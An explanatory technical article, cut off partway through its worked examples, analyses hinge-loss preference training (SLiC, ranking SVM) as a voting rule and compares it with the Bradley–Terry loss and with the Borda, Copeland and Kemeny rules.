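# Hinge and margin losses (SLiC, ranking SVM) as rules for combining conflicting preferences

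## Background: comparisons, hinge losses and voting rules

Preference learning turns comparisons into scores. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a training program adjusts the scores so that preferred responses tend to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this method to build a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and use the comparisons to adjust the language model's probabilities directly.

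In either case, a loss function measures how badly the current scores fit the comparisons, and training lowers the total loss. The standard choice for reward models is the Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. This loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. The hinge loss, max(0, δ − gap), is zero once the gap reaches a set margin δ. With δ = 1, the loss is 1.5 if the preferred response scores 0.5 lower than the other, 0.6 if it scores 0.4 higher, and zero if it scores higher by 1 or more.

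### Why fitting scores amounts to voting

Suppose that n people compare responses i and j to one prompt, and that a share p(i,j) of them prefers i. Write s(i) for the score of response i. For any loss ℓ that depends only on the gap, the pair then contributes

n × [ p(i,j) · ℓ(s(i) − s(j)) + (1 − p(i,j)) · ℓ(s(j) − s(i)) ]

to the total. Who voted which way has dropped out, and only the vote share remains. Training therefore takes in a table of vote shares and puts out one list of scores, which is to say one ranking. A procedure that turns many people's conflicting preferences into one ranking is a voting rule, whether or not its designers thought of it as one.

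Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual reading treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When people really do want different things, there is no shared truth to recover, and the choice of loss determines whose preference prevails.

Scores cannot always match every majority preference, because scores put the options in order and majority preferences can form a cycle. Take three people with the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so no list of scores can match all three majorities. In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, an early paper on learning scores from pairs, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer noted the same obstacle in statistical terms, that the best predictions for each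 pair can be intransitive. Their method gives each object a single utility value, so when those predictions are intransitive it must contradict at least one of them.

### The ranking SVM and SLiC

The ranking SVM adapts the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can, to the task of ordering things. Its best-known version comes from Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, published in 2002. He drew his comparisons from search logs: a user who skips the second link and clicks the third has probably judged the third more relevant. Each document's score is w·Φ, a weighted sum of features Φ that describe how well the document matches the query, and training looks for the weights w that

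minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξ, subject to gap ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0 for every comparison.

The slack ξ is the amount by which a comparison falls short of the margin, here fixed at 1. The smallest slack that satisfies both constraints is max(0, 1 − gap), so the slack is the hinge loss and the constraints can go. Chapelle and Keerthi (2009), in *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs*, write the objective in this unconstrained way, as ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the losses. Dividing through by C gives

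(λ/2)‖w‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − gap), with λ = 1/C.

A large C therefore corresponds to a small penalty λ. With free scores, where each response has its own score, the features are one indicator per response, so the weights are the scores and ‖w‖² is the sum of squared scores.

Three conventions affect whether a value of C can be copied from one implementation to another. Herbrich and his co-authors omit the factor ½, so their C equals 2/λ. A program that averages the loss over N comparisons instead of summing it has C = 1/(Nλ). Implementations called "RankSVM" also differ in the loss they use. Chapelle and Keerthi's own code squares the hinge, while the SVMLight software they compare it against does not.

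Joachims wanted to minimise the number of discordant pairs, which are pairs that the learned ranking orders differently from the target. Finding the weights that minimise this number is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The hinge loss is a tractable substitute. It is at least 1 whenever the gap is zero or negative, so the summed slack is never less than the number of discordant pairs. The resulting problem is also convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum.

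SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, carries the hinge over to language models. The score of a response y to a prompt x is now log P(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human preferences with the objective

max(0, δ − log P(y⁺|x) + log P(y⁻|x)) − κ · log P(y_ref|x),

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the other one, and y_ref a reference text. The first term is the hinge loss on the gap in log-probability, and the experiments used a margin of 1.0. The second is a cross-entropy term, the ordinary training loss for imitating a text. It keeps the model close to where supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) had left it. Zhao and colleagues write its weight as λ, but κ is not the penalty λ of the ranking SVM. It rewards probability on one particular text, whereas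 the SVM penalty shrinks all scores towards zero.

SLiC can get its comparisons in two ways, and the choice matters if we read SLiC as a vote. The first uses the human judgements directly. In the second, the model generates several responses, and a separate ranking model, trained on the human judgements, picks winners in a knockout tournament. Each pair in the tournament has a single verdict, so any disagreement among the original raters is gone before the hinge loss is applied.

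A later variant of SLiC, from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), replaces log P(y|x) with the log-ratio log[P(y|x)/P_ref(y|x)], where the reference model P_ref comes from the supervised model. A response's score is then how much more likely training has made it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method without a reward model, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the same log-ratios, so Liu and colleagues describe DPO as logistic regression and SLiC as almost a support vector machine. They dropped the cross-entropy term after finding no significant gain from it. Their loss is max(0, 1 − γ · gap), which equals γ · max(0, 1/γ − gap), so the margin is 1/γ. Their usual setting of γ = 0.05 gives a margin of 20 on log-ratios, whereas SLiC-HF used a margin of 1.0 on log-probabilities.

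Practitioners are most likely to meet this version. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, lists "hinge" as an alternative to the default Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can switch from one voting rule to another by changing one setting. The page also states that the parameter beta is the reciprocal of the margin, so a beta of 0.1 means a margin of 10. PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss* describes the same loss in a second library.

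### Voting rules on one table

Five people rank three responses. Three rank them a > b > c, and two rank them b > c > a. The table shows the share of people who prefer the row response to the column response, and two scores computed from those shares.

| Response | over a | over b | over c | Net Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
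| c | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | −1.2 | 0 |

The net Borda score of response i is the sum of 2p(i,j) − 1 over all other responses j. Each term is i's lead over j in votes, divided by the number of voters, so a three–two win adds 0.2 and a unanimous win adds 1. For b the sum is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, and the Borda ranking is b > a > c.

A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority, whatever the size of the majority. Response a beats b and c, and b beats only c, so the Copeland ranking is a > b > c. A response that beats every other response by majority, as a does, is a Condorcet winner. Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner, as in the cycle above.

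The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with individual votes. The order a > b > c has four, because it contradicts the two dissenters on two pairs each. The Borda order b > a > c has five, because it contradicts three people on a against b and two on a against c. The other four orders have more, so Kemeny agrees with Copeland here. If each voter's ranking is a target for the ranking SVM, these disagreements are its discordant pairs. In that sense, Joachims wanted to compute something like a Kemeny ranking and used the hinge because the exact problem was too hard.

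Two properties help distinguish such rules. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the output ranks it strictly above the other. All five people in the table prefer b to c, and all three rules put b above c. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the output is that ranking. Borda violates this in the table, because the majority ranking is a > b > c and Borda puts b first. Copeland and Kemeny always satisfy it. When m responses have a majority ranking, their Copeland scores in that order are m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0. Kemeny chooses the same ranking because any other order would contradict the majority on at least one pair without reducing disagreement on any other.

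Whether that failure is a fault depends on what we want from a collective choice. Two of the five people rank a last, and nobody ranks b last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. They also report the standard complaint that this can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

### Why the Bradley–Terry loss ranks by Borda

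The Bradley–Terry loss is the benchmark for the hinge loss because its voting rule is known exactly. When each response's score can vary freely and every pair is compared equally often, minimizing it ranks responses by Borda count. The argument has two steps, and Halpern and colleagues give it in a slightly more general form.

Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Under the Bradley–Terry model σ(s(i) − s(j)) is the predicted share of people who prefer i to j. Differentiating the total loss with respect to s(i) gives, up to the number of votes per pair,

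Σ over j ≠ i of [ σ(s(i) − s(j)) − p(i,j) ].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so the model's predicted wins for i, summed over its opponents, equal i's actual wins, even if every individual prediction is wrong.

Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − s(k)) over all responses k. At t = s(i), the term for k = i is σ(0) = ½, so f(s(i)) equals the observed wins of i plus ½. Every term of f rises with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has more observed wins. The net Borda score is twice the observed wins minus a constant, so it ranks the responses in the same order as s.

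In the five-voter table, the fitted scores, shifted to sum to zero, are about 0.62 for b, 0.31 for a and −0.93 for c. The model therefore predicts that 42% of people prefer a to b and 78% prefer a to c, when the actual figure is 60% in both cases. The two errors cancel, so the total for a is 1.2 in both the data and the model. In matching this total, the fit reverses the majority for a over b.

Halpern and colleagues trace the identity between observed and predicted wins to Zermelo and then to Bradley and Terry, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a recent proof for RLHF. A penalty on squared scores does not change the ranking, because it adds λ · s(i) to the derivative, so f(t) becomes f(t) + λt, which still rises with t. The penalty also helps when one response wins every comparison unanimously, since the loss would otherwise push that response's score up without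 limit.

This result depends, however, on the assumption of equally many comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on how the developers sampled the pairs. The ranking can change too. Suppose that the developers draw both responses of each pair at random and that c makes up a fraction q of the draws. Wins against c then count in proportion to q, and b's lead over a in expected wins is 0.4q − 0.1(1 − q). Response b comes first only if q exceeds one fifth. Below that, a comes first, even though the voters' preferences are the same. The tournaments in SLiC-HF are far from equal sampling, since they compare only three of the six possible pairs among four candidates.

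The equivalence with Borda also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, and this assumption matters at least as much. A real reward model computes its scores from shared features, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and co-authors which shows that, with linear features, a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry and the hinge, can rank a response below one that every voter likes less.

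### The question for the hinge

On the five-voter table Borda picks b and Copeland picks a, and it is not obvious which of them a hinge loss should resemble. Response b leads under Borda because all five voters prefer it to c. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, widening the gap between b and c always lowers the loss on those five votes, whereas under the hinge their loss is zero once the gap reaches δ. If a large majority then counted for no more than a narrow one, the hinge would treat majorities roughly as Copeland does. The Bradley–Terry loss is known to do this when the vote shares are discarded first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority label for each pair, and that a fit to such labels ranks by Copeland. Perhaps the hinge does something similar with every vote left in the data.

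But the remaining votes include those of the minority. As long as a scores above b, the two people who prefer b have a negative gap, so their margin is unmet and their loss grows as a's lead grows. Split comparisons therefore keep their vote shares in the calculation, and Borda adds up vote shares. Whether ignoring comparisons whose margin is met brings the ranking closer to Copeland depends on which comparisons meet it and how the rest affect the scores.

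## Working out what the loss does to a single pair

Suppose for now that no third response affects the scores of two responses, i and j. Let p be the vote share p(i,j), with the responses labelled so that p is at least ½, and let g be the gap s(i) − s(j). The hinge loss on this pair is then a function of g that is simple enough to minimise by hand.

### The best gap

A person who prefers i contributes max(0, δ − g) to the loss. For a person who prefers j the gap has the opposite sign, so the contribution is max(0, δ + g). The average loss per vote is

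L(g) = p · max(0, δ − g) + (1 − p) · max(0, δ + g).

The first maximum changes form at g = δ and the second at g = −δ, so L consists of three straight pieces.

| Range of the gap | L(g) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| g below −δ | p(δ − g) | −p |
| g between −δ and δ | δ − (2p − 1)g | −(2p − 1) |
| g above δ | (1 − p)(δ + g) | 1 − p |

When p lies strictly between ½ and 1, the first two slopes are negative and the third is positive. The loss therefore falls until the gap reaches δ and then rises, so the best gap is δ for any p in this range. The vote share affects only the height of the minimum, which is 2(1 − p)δ. With δ = 1, the losses at gaps of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.8 and 1.2 for a 60–40 split, and 1, 0.2 and 0.3 for a 90–10 split, so both splits have their minimum at a gap of 1.

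If everyone prefers i, the third slope is zero, and any gap of at least δ gives zero loss. If the vote is a tie, the middle slope is zero, and every gap from −δ to δ gives the same loss, including those that put i or j ahead by the full margin. The gap the model learns then depends on the starting scores or on other terms in the objective. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, reach the same three cases for the support vector machine, with the margin fixed at 1.

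### The forces on the gap

Gradient descent moves the gap in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves it faster where the slope is steeper, so we can read the slope as a force. Inside the margin, every vote exerts a force of the same size. A share p of the voters pull the gap wider and a share 1 − p pull it narrower, so the net pull is 2p − 1.

Once the gap exceeds the margin, the majority's votes have zero loss and no longer affect the gap. The minority's votes still pull it back with force 1 − p. If the vote is unanimous, nothing pulls it back.

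Suppose ten people vote six to four. While the gap is smaller than the margin, the six votes widen it and the four narrow it, which leaves a net widening push of 0.2, averaged over the ten votes. Once the gap exceeds the margin, the six votes have no effect and the four push it back with 0.4, twice as much. With nine votes to one, the widening push is 0.8 and the push back is only 0.1. The two are equal when the majority is two thirds.

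These forces matter when something else also acts on the gap, such as comparisons of i or j with other responses. The gap stays at exactly δ as long as the outside force is at most 2p − 1 when it pushes to narrow the gap, or 1 − p when it pushes to widen it. A unanimous pair and a 51–49 pair both have a target of δ, but the unanimous pair resists narrowing with a force of up to 1, compared with only 0.02 for the 51–49 pair. The unanimous pair does not resist widening, while the 51–49 pair resists it with a force of up to 0.49.

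When a split pair is at rest, the minority's votes pull with total force 1 − p, so the majority's votes must also add up to 1 − p, although there are more of them. This is possible because the hinge has no single slope at its corner. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, give the corresponding condition for support vector machines, in which an example short of the margin has full weight, an example past it has none, and an example exactly on it can have any weight in between.

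The total force still active at the best gap is thus 2(1 − p), or 0.8 for a 60–40 split, 0.2 for 90–10 and zero for a unanimous vote. Bartlett and Tewari also report a theorem by Steinwart that, under some conditions, the fraction of training examples that affect a support vector machine's solution approaches the average of the same quantity, written 2·min(p, 1 − p), as the data grow. Contested comparisons therefore influence the final fit far out of proportion to their number. If half of the pairs in a dataset split 60–40 and half split 95–5, and each gap could settle at its own optimum, the first half would supply eight ninths of the remaining force.

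### Adding the penalty

The penalty (λ/2) × (sum of squared scores) changes the target as well as the forces. For a given gap g, the sum of squares is smallest when the scores sit evenly around zero, at s(i) = g/2 and s(j) = −g/2. The penalty is then λg²/4, and inside the margin the objective becomes

δ − (2p − 1)g + λg²/4.

Its slope is zero at g = 2(2p − 1)/λ. If that value exceeds δ, the objective is still falling when the gap reaches δ and rises afterwards, so the minimum stays at δ. Together these give

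best gap = the smaller of δ and 2(2p − 1)/λ.

With δ = λ = 1, the best gap is 0.4 for a 60% majority, 0.8 for 70%, and 1 for every majority of 75% or more. In general, the gap is proportional to 2p − 1, the lead in votes, which Borda also adds up, until it reaches the margin at a vote share of ½ + λδ/4, and it stays at the margin for any larger share. If λδ is greater than 2, even a unanimous vote leaves the gap below the margin.

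The penalty also determines the gap in the two cases where the hinge loss alone does not. A tie gives a gap of zero, and a unanimous vote gives a gap of δ, the smallest that minimises the hinge loss, provided the penalty is weak enough for the gap to reach δ.

Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, analyzes a related loss, a straight line with no corner. Without a penalty, the best score is infinite whenever one label has a majority. With a penalty, the score at each point is a sum of the labels, weighted by how similar their examples are to that point. If no gap ever reaches the hinge's margin, the hinge loss equals this straight-line loss plus a constant, so it also adds up the labels.

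As with C, the effect of λ depends on whether the program sums the loss or averages it. The formula above averages over the votes on the pair. Summing over n votes multiplies the votes' force by n, so the best gap becomes the smaller of δ and 2n(2p − 1)/λ. For five people who split three to two, with δ = λ = 1, averaging gives a gap of 0.4, while summing gives 2, which the margin caps at 1. Under summing, a pair with fifty votes needs a smaller majority share to reach the margin than a pair with five.

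Stopping training early has much the same effect as the penalty. Suppose the scores start equal and plain gradient descent runs in small steps on the averaged loss, without the penalty. The score of i rises at rate 2p − 1 and that of j falls at the same rate, so the gap widens at rate 2(2p − 1) until it reaches δ. After a training time T (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), the gap is the smaller of δ and 2(2p − 1)T. This is the penalty formula with T in place of 1/λ. A 51% majority takes fifty times as long to reach the margin as a unanimous one, and many training runs will end before it does. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) also counts early stopping among the practical forms of regularisation, alongside weight decay. The match is no longer exact with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients.

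### Comparison with Bradley–Terry

For the Bradley–Terry loss, the slope of the average loss on one pair is σ(g) − p. It is zero where σ(g) = p, so the best gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the vote. As the vote approaches unanimity, the log-odds grow without limit, and at 100% no finite gap is best. With the penalty, the best gap solves σ(g) + λg/2 = p, which has a finite solution for every vote share. The table gives the best gaps for both losses, with a margin of 1 for the hinge.

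| Vote share | Hinge, no penalty | Hinge, λ = 1 | Bradley–Terry, no penalty | Bradley–Terry, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | any from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| 100% | any of 1 or more | 1 | unbounded | 0.67 |

The penalised hinge and the unpenalised Bradley–Terry loss give nearly the same gap at 60% and 70% only because λ is set to 1. Close to an even split, the log-odds are about 4(p − ½), while the hinge formula gives 4(p − ½)/λ. It is fairer to compare the two columns with λ = 1. There the hinge gap rises faster and then stays flat from 75% upward, while the Bradley–Terry gap keeps rising up to unanimity.

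Without a penalty, the hinge has a larger target gap than the logistic loss for narrow majorities and a smaller one for wide majorities, with the crossover at about 73% when δ = 1. In the later variant of SLiC, which usually has a margin of 20, the best gap for a 51% majority is 20. Reaching it would multiply the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's by about 485 million. DPO with the same coefficient, 0.05, has a best gap of only 0.8 for that pair, and 8.1 for a 60% majority. But a near-tie pushes the gap up only weakly, so training is unlikely to get near 20, and the length of training may affect the outcome more than the margin does.

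### The classification result

A single pair is a small classification problem, so statisticians studied this calculation long before anyone applied it to language models. The label is the response a voter picks, and the classifier that makes the fewest errors always predicts the majority's choice. According to Lin, his 1999 paper showed that minimising the hinge loss over all possible scores gives a score of +1 where the first label has the majority and −1 where the second has it.

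Bartlett and colleagues turned this into a general test. They call a loss classification-calibrated if preventing the gap from favouring the majority always raises the minimum expected loss. With that restriction, the best gap for the hinge is zero, where the expected loss is δ. Without it, the minimum is 2(1 − p)δ. The difference, (2p − 1)δ, is positive for any majority, so the hinge is classification-calibrated.

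They also prove that a convex loss passes exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a gap of zero. The hinge meets this condition only when its margin δ is positive. With δ = 0, the corner of the hinge sits at zero, and the average loss is (1 − p)g for positive gaps and −pg for negative ones. A gap of zero is then best for every split vote, so the best gap no longer indicates which side has the majority. Any positive margin, however small, puts the best gap back on the majority's side, as long as there is no penalty.

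The Bradley–Terry loss is also calibrated, so calibration alone gives no reason to prefer the hinge. We can recover the vote share from a Bradley–Terry gap, since p = σ(g), but a hinge gap without a penalty shows only which side has the majority. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, concludes that the outputs of a support vector machine cluster at plus and minus the margin and carry no reliable information about probabilities. Bartlett and Tewari add that this holds for every range of vote shares, however narrow. Someone auditing a reward model therefore can't tell from a gap of δ whether the majority was 51% or 99%.

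With a squared hinge, the expected loss p(δ − g)² + (1 − p)(δ + g)² is smallest at a gap of g = δ(2p − 1), so the vote share p can be recovered from the gap. Zhang lists this minimiser for δ = 1 and counts it as an advantage over the ordinary hinge. A ranking SVM with a squared hinge, such as Chapelle and Keerthi's, therefore keeps information about the vote share that the ordinary one discards.

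The single-pair result assumes that training can set each gap freely, but in practice two things prevent this. One is that responses appear in several pairs, which links their gaps. An and colleagues stress that the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the majority on every pair taken alone but ranks by Borda when several responses compete. They also label the hinge "Borda-like scoring" in a table. The single-pair calculation gives some reason to doubt that this label holds in general, because Borda scores depend on the size of each majority and the hinge's best gap reflects that size only below the margin.

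The other obstacle is shared features. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) gives a two-dimensional counterexample in which points are spread evenly over a disc and the best possible classifier is a straight line. For every hinge margin and an arbitrarily small chance of a flipped label, there is a pattern of flips for which minimising the hinge loss gives a worse line. A little disagreement can therefore cause the hinge to fail even when the model can represent the right answer.

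### When each pair has one label

So far p has been the share of all voters, but many preference datasets record only one judgement per pair. The human feedback that Zhao and colleagues used for SLiC-HF contains about 64,000 preferences, and each pair enters the loss with one response marked as preferred. The measured vote share for such a pair is 1 or 0, however divided people are. The calculation for p = 1 therefore applies, so the pull is 1, any gap of at least δ is best, and there is no hold-back. People who would have voted the other way don't affect the loss on this pair, because the dataset doesn't include their votes.

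The label may also come from the minority. If 60% of people prefer i and a developer asks one person at random, the label has a 40% chance of favouring j. With free scores, minimising the hinge loss then puts j ahead by at least the full margin, just as it would have put i ahead if the label had favoured i.

Whether disagreement disappears from the trained model depends on how much the model generalises. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with a similar pair of responses and one vote, and 60% of people prefer the first kind of response. If every response has its own score and training starts from equal scores, about 600 gaps end at δ and 400 at −δ, and no single gap shows that people disagree. If the features force all 1,000 pairs to have the same gap, the votes are pooled and the total loss is 1,000 times L(g) with p = 0.6. The best gap is then δ in the majority's favour, and the minority's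 hold-back of 0.4 applies again. A real reward model lies somewhere between these cases, so the number of labels per pair does not by itself determine how it treats disagreement.

The hinge has a clear advantage over the unpenalised Bradley–Terry loss when a pair has only one vote, because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening the gap between the two scores for as long as training lasts. The same difference arises when developers collect many votes and keep only the majority label, except that the label then always favours the majority's choice. A 51% majority then has the same effect on training as a unanimous vote.

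## Computing the ranking when several responses are compared

For a single split pair, the hinge loss is smallest when the gap is exactly δ. With three or more responses, the gap can't be δ for every pair, because if a leads b by δ and b leads c by δ, then a leads c by 2δ. The ranking depends on which pairs have a different gap. Gao and Zhou (2012) use this conflict in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* to prove that minimising the total hinge loss differs from minimising the loss on each pair separately.

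The calculations below assume free scores, no penalty and equally many comparisons for every pair. No comparison links responses to different prompts, so each prompt is a separate problem. Up to a constant factor, the total loss for one prompt is

L = Σ p(i,j) · max(0, δ − (s(i) − s(j))),

where the sum runs over ordered pairs, so that the votes for i over j and the votes for j over i each have their own term.

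### The balance condition

The forces from the single-pair calculation now add up over all the pairs in which a response appears. Write w(i,j) for the total force with which the votes for i over j push i up and j down, which we can call their active weight. Then

- w(i,j) = p(i,j) if s(i) − s(j) is less than δ,
- w(i,j) lies anywhere from 0 to p(i,j) if s(i) − s(j) equals δ,
- w(i,j) = 0 if s(i) − s(j) is greater than δ.

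The loss is convex, so a list of scores minimises it exactly when no response has a net force on it. In other words, there must be active weights that follow these three rules and satisfy, for every response i,

Σ over j of w(i,j) = Σ over j of w(j,i).

The left side adds up the votes that raise i's score, and the right side adds up those that lower it. In the corresponding condition for the Bradley–Terry loss, every vote enters the sum, whatever the score gap.

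Of the five voters from the background section, three rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a, so Copeland puts a first and Borda puts b first. Suppose a and b both score δ and c scores 0.

| Votes | Share | Gap in their favour | Active weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| b over a | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a over c | 0.6 | δ | 0.2 |
| c over a | 0.4 | −δ | 0.4 |
| b over c | 1.0 | δ | 0.2 |

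The votes pull a up with 0.6 + 0.2 and down with 0.4 + 0.4. They pull b up with 0.4 + 0.2 and down with 0.6, and they pull c up with 0.4 and down with 0.2 + 0.2. The upward and downward pulls on each response are equal, so these scores are optimal. The hinge loss therefore gives a tie between a and b, which differs from the result of both rules.

The tie has a loss of 1.8δ. The Copeland order a > b > c and the Borda order b > a > c each have a loss of 2δ when neighbours are a full margin apart. The optimum ties a and b because it keeps each of them exactly one margin above c, even though 60% of the votes between a and b push them apart.

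### The linear program and its dual

As with the ranking SVM, we can replace each hinge term by a slack ξ(i,j). The problem is then to

minimise Σ p(i,j) · ξ(i,j), subject to ξ(i,j) ≥ δ − s(i) + s(j) and ξ(i,j) ≥ 0.

Both the objective and the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose best value equals that of the first. Here the dual is to

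maximise δ · Σ w(i,j), subject to 0 ≤ w(i,j) ≤ p(i,j) and the balance condition at every response.

It is easy to see why the dual gives a lower bound. Take any scores and any balanced weights w. Since w(i,j) is at most p(i,j),

Σ p(i,j) · ξ(i,j) ≥ Σ w(i,j) · ξ(i,j) ≥ Σ w(i,j) · (δ − s(i) + s(j)) = δ · Σ w(i,j).

The scores cancel in the last step because each s(i) is subtracted as often as it is added. The two inequalities become equalities exactly when w follows the three rules for active weights. This also gives a test for uniqueness. If some optimal w has a weight strictly between 0 and p(i,j), then the gap on that pair is δ in every optimal list of scores. In the table above, this holds for a over c and b over c, so the tie between a and b is the only solution.

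If we draw each vote as an arrow from the rejected response to the preferred one, a set of balanced weights is a circulation, a flow that enters and leaves each response at the same rate. The dual problem is to find the largest circulation that the votes can carry. Any circulation can be split into cycles. Around a cycle of k votes the gaps add up to zero, so the losses on those votes add up to at least kδ, whatever the scores. For example, two opposing votes on the same pair form a cycle of length two, so their losses add up to at least 2δ.

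In the five-voter example, the largest circulation is 1.8. Cycles between a and b with weight 0.4 contribute 0.8, and cycles between a and c with weight 0.2 contribute 0.4. The remaining 0.6 comes from three-vote cycles (a over b, b over c, c over a) with weight 0.2. The minimum loss thus measures how much of the vote weight can be assigned to cycles. If the votes contain no cycle, some list of scores meets every margin and the loss is zero.

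### Scores in whole multiples of the margin

At least one optimal list of scores consists entirely of whole multiples of δ. Take any optimal list and divide every score by δ. Add the same random number between 0 and 1 to every score, then round each result down to a whole number. Whole-number gaps between scores stay the same, while a gap of 1.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, which averages to 1.3. Because the hinge loss is linear between consecutive multiples of δ, the average loss after rounding equals the original loss. The original loss was the minimum, so at least one rounded list must also achieve it.

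These scores need not leave any level empty either. If two neighbouring groups of responses are more than δ apart, every vote for the upper group over the lower one has zero loss. Moving the groups closer until they are δ apart can only reduce the loss on votes from people who disagree. So with m responses, there is an optimum that uses at most m levels, at heights 0, δ, 2δ and so on. The size of δ only sets the spacing, so under the present assumptions margins of 1 and 20 give the same ranking once training has converged, although adding a penalty changes this.

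Uematsu and Lee, in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, found the same staircase in a narrower setting, where each item is labeled good or bad and every comparison pairs a good item with a bad one. They proved that when the optimum is unique, the scores of consecutive items in the ranking differ by either zero or exactly one margin. In a simulation with 2,000 good and 2,000 bad items, a ranking SVM learned scores with visible steps, even though the underlying quality varied smoothly.

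### The link to agony

When δ = 1, network researchers call this problem agony. Given a directed graph, such as a record of who emails whom in a company, they look for the hierarchy that best fits the direction of the links. Each node u gets a whole-number rank r(u), and a link from u to v gets a penalty of max(0, r(u) − r(v) + 1). The penalty is 0 if the link climbs at least one rank, 1 if it joins equals, and 1 more for each rank it descends. If every link runs from the rejected response to the preferred one, the penalty is max(0, 1 − gap), which is the hinge loss.

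Tatti (2019), in *Tiers for peers*, covers weighted links, which voting needs. He shows that minimum agony and the largest circulation are dual problems, and that the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, which guarantees whole-number ranks. An existing algorithm for circulations then finds an exact optimum. For m responses and E ordered pairs of responses with at least one vote, its running time grows as E · log m · (E + m log m). Ten responses give at most 90 such pairs, so computing the ranking for one prompt is a very small problem.

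Much larger cases are also feasible. *Faster way to agony*, an earlier paper by Tatti, gives an algorithm for links of equal weight. Its worst-case time is of order E², compared with mE² for the method of Gupte and colleagues, who introduced agony. Tatti's algorithm took 7 seconds on a network of about 104,000 links and two and a half hours on one of about 5.1 million, which the older method had not finished after 24 hours. The algorithm keeps both a ranking and a circulation, and improves one or the other at each step. The circulation gives a lower bound on the loss, so a user who stops early still knows how far the current ranking could be from the optimum.

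The shape of the penalty determines whether an exact solution is practical. If every contradicted vote receives the same penalty, however far apart the two responses are, the task is the Kemeny rule, known for graphs as the feedback arc set problem, and is NP-hard. Tatti proves that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any convex penalty on violations, but is NP-hard for a broad class of concave penalties, which flatten out as the violation grows. The hinge grows linearly with the violation, which puts it on the border between the two, so it is about as close to counting disagreements as a loss can come before exact optimisation becomes intractable in general. The examples below depart from the majority because the hinge penalises a contradicted vote more the further apart the two responses are.

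### Example 1: two opposite rankings

A share p > 1/2 of the voters ranks a > b > c, and the rest rank c > b > a. Every pair has the same split, so the majority ranking is a > b > c. Set δ = 1 and consider three kinds of score.

| Scores of a, b, c | Loss | At p = 60% | At p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 7(1 − p) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1, t, 0, for any t from 0 to 1 | 5 − 4p | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

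In the first row, every majority vote meets its margin. A dissenter's loss is 2 on a against b, 2 on b against c and 3 on a against c, for a total of 7. In the second row, the pair a and b has a gap of 1 − t and a loss of pt + (1 − p)(2 − t), and the pair b and c has a gap of t and a loss of p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 + t). These losses add up to 3 − 2p, so t cancels. The pair a and c adds 2(1 − p), for a total of 5 − 4p.

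The full order has the lower loss when 7(1 − p) is less than 5 − 4p, that is, when p exceeds two thirds. Below that, minimizing the hinge loss puts a one margin above c, and b can take any score from c's to a's. At 60%, the scores (1, 1, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0) all have a loss of 2.6. The Bradley–Terry loss has a single solution at 60%, about 0.27 for a, 0 for b and −0.27 for c, and it keeps the order a > b > c for any majority.

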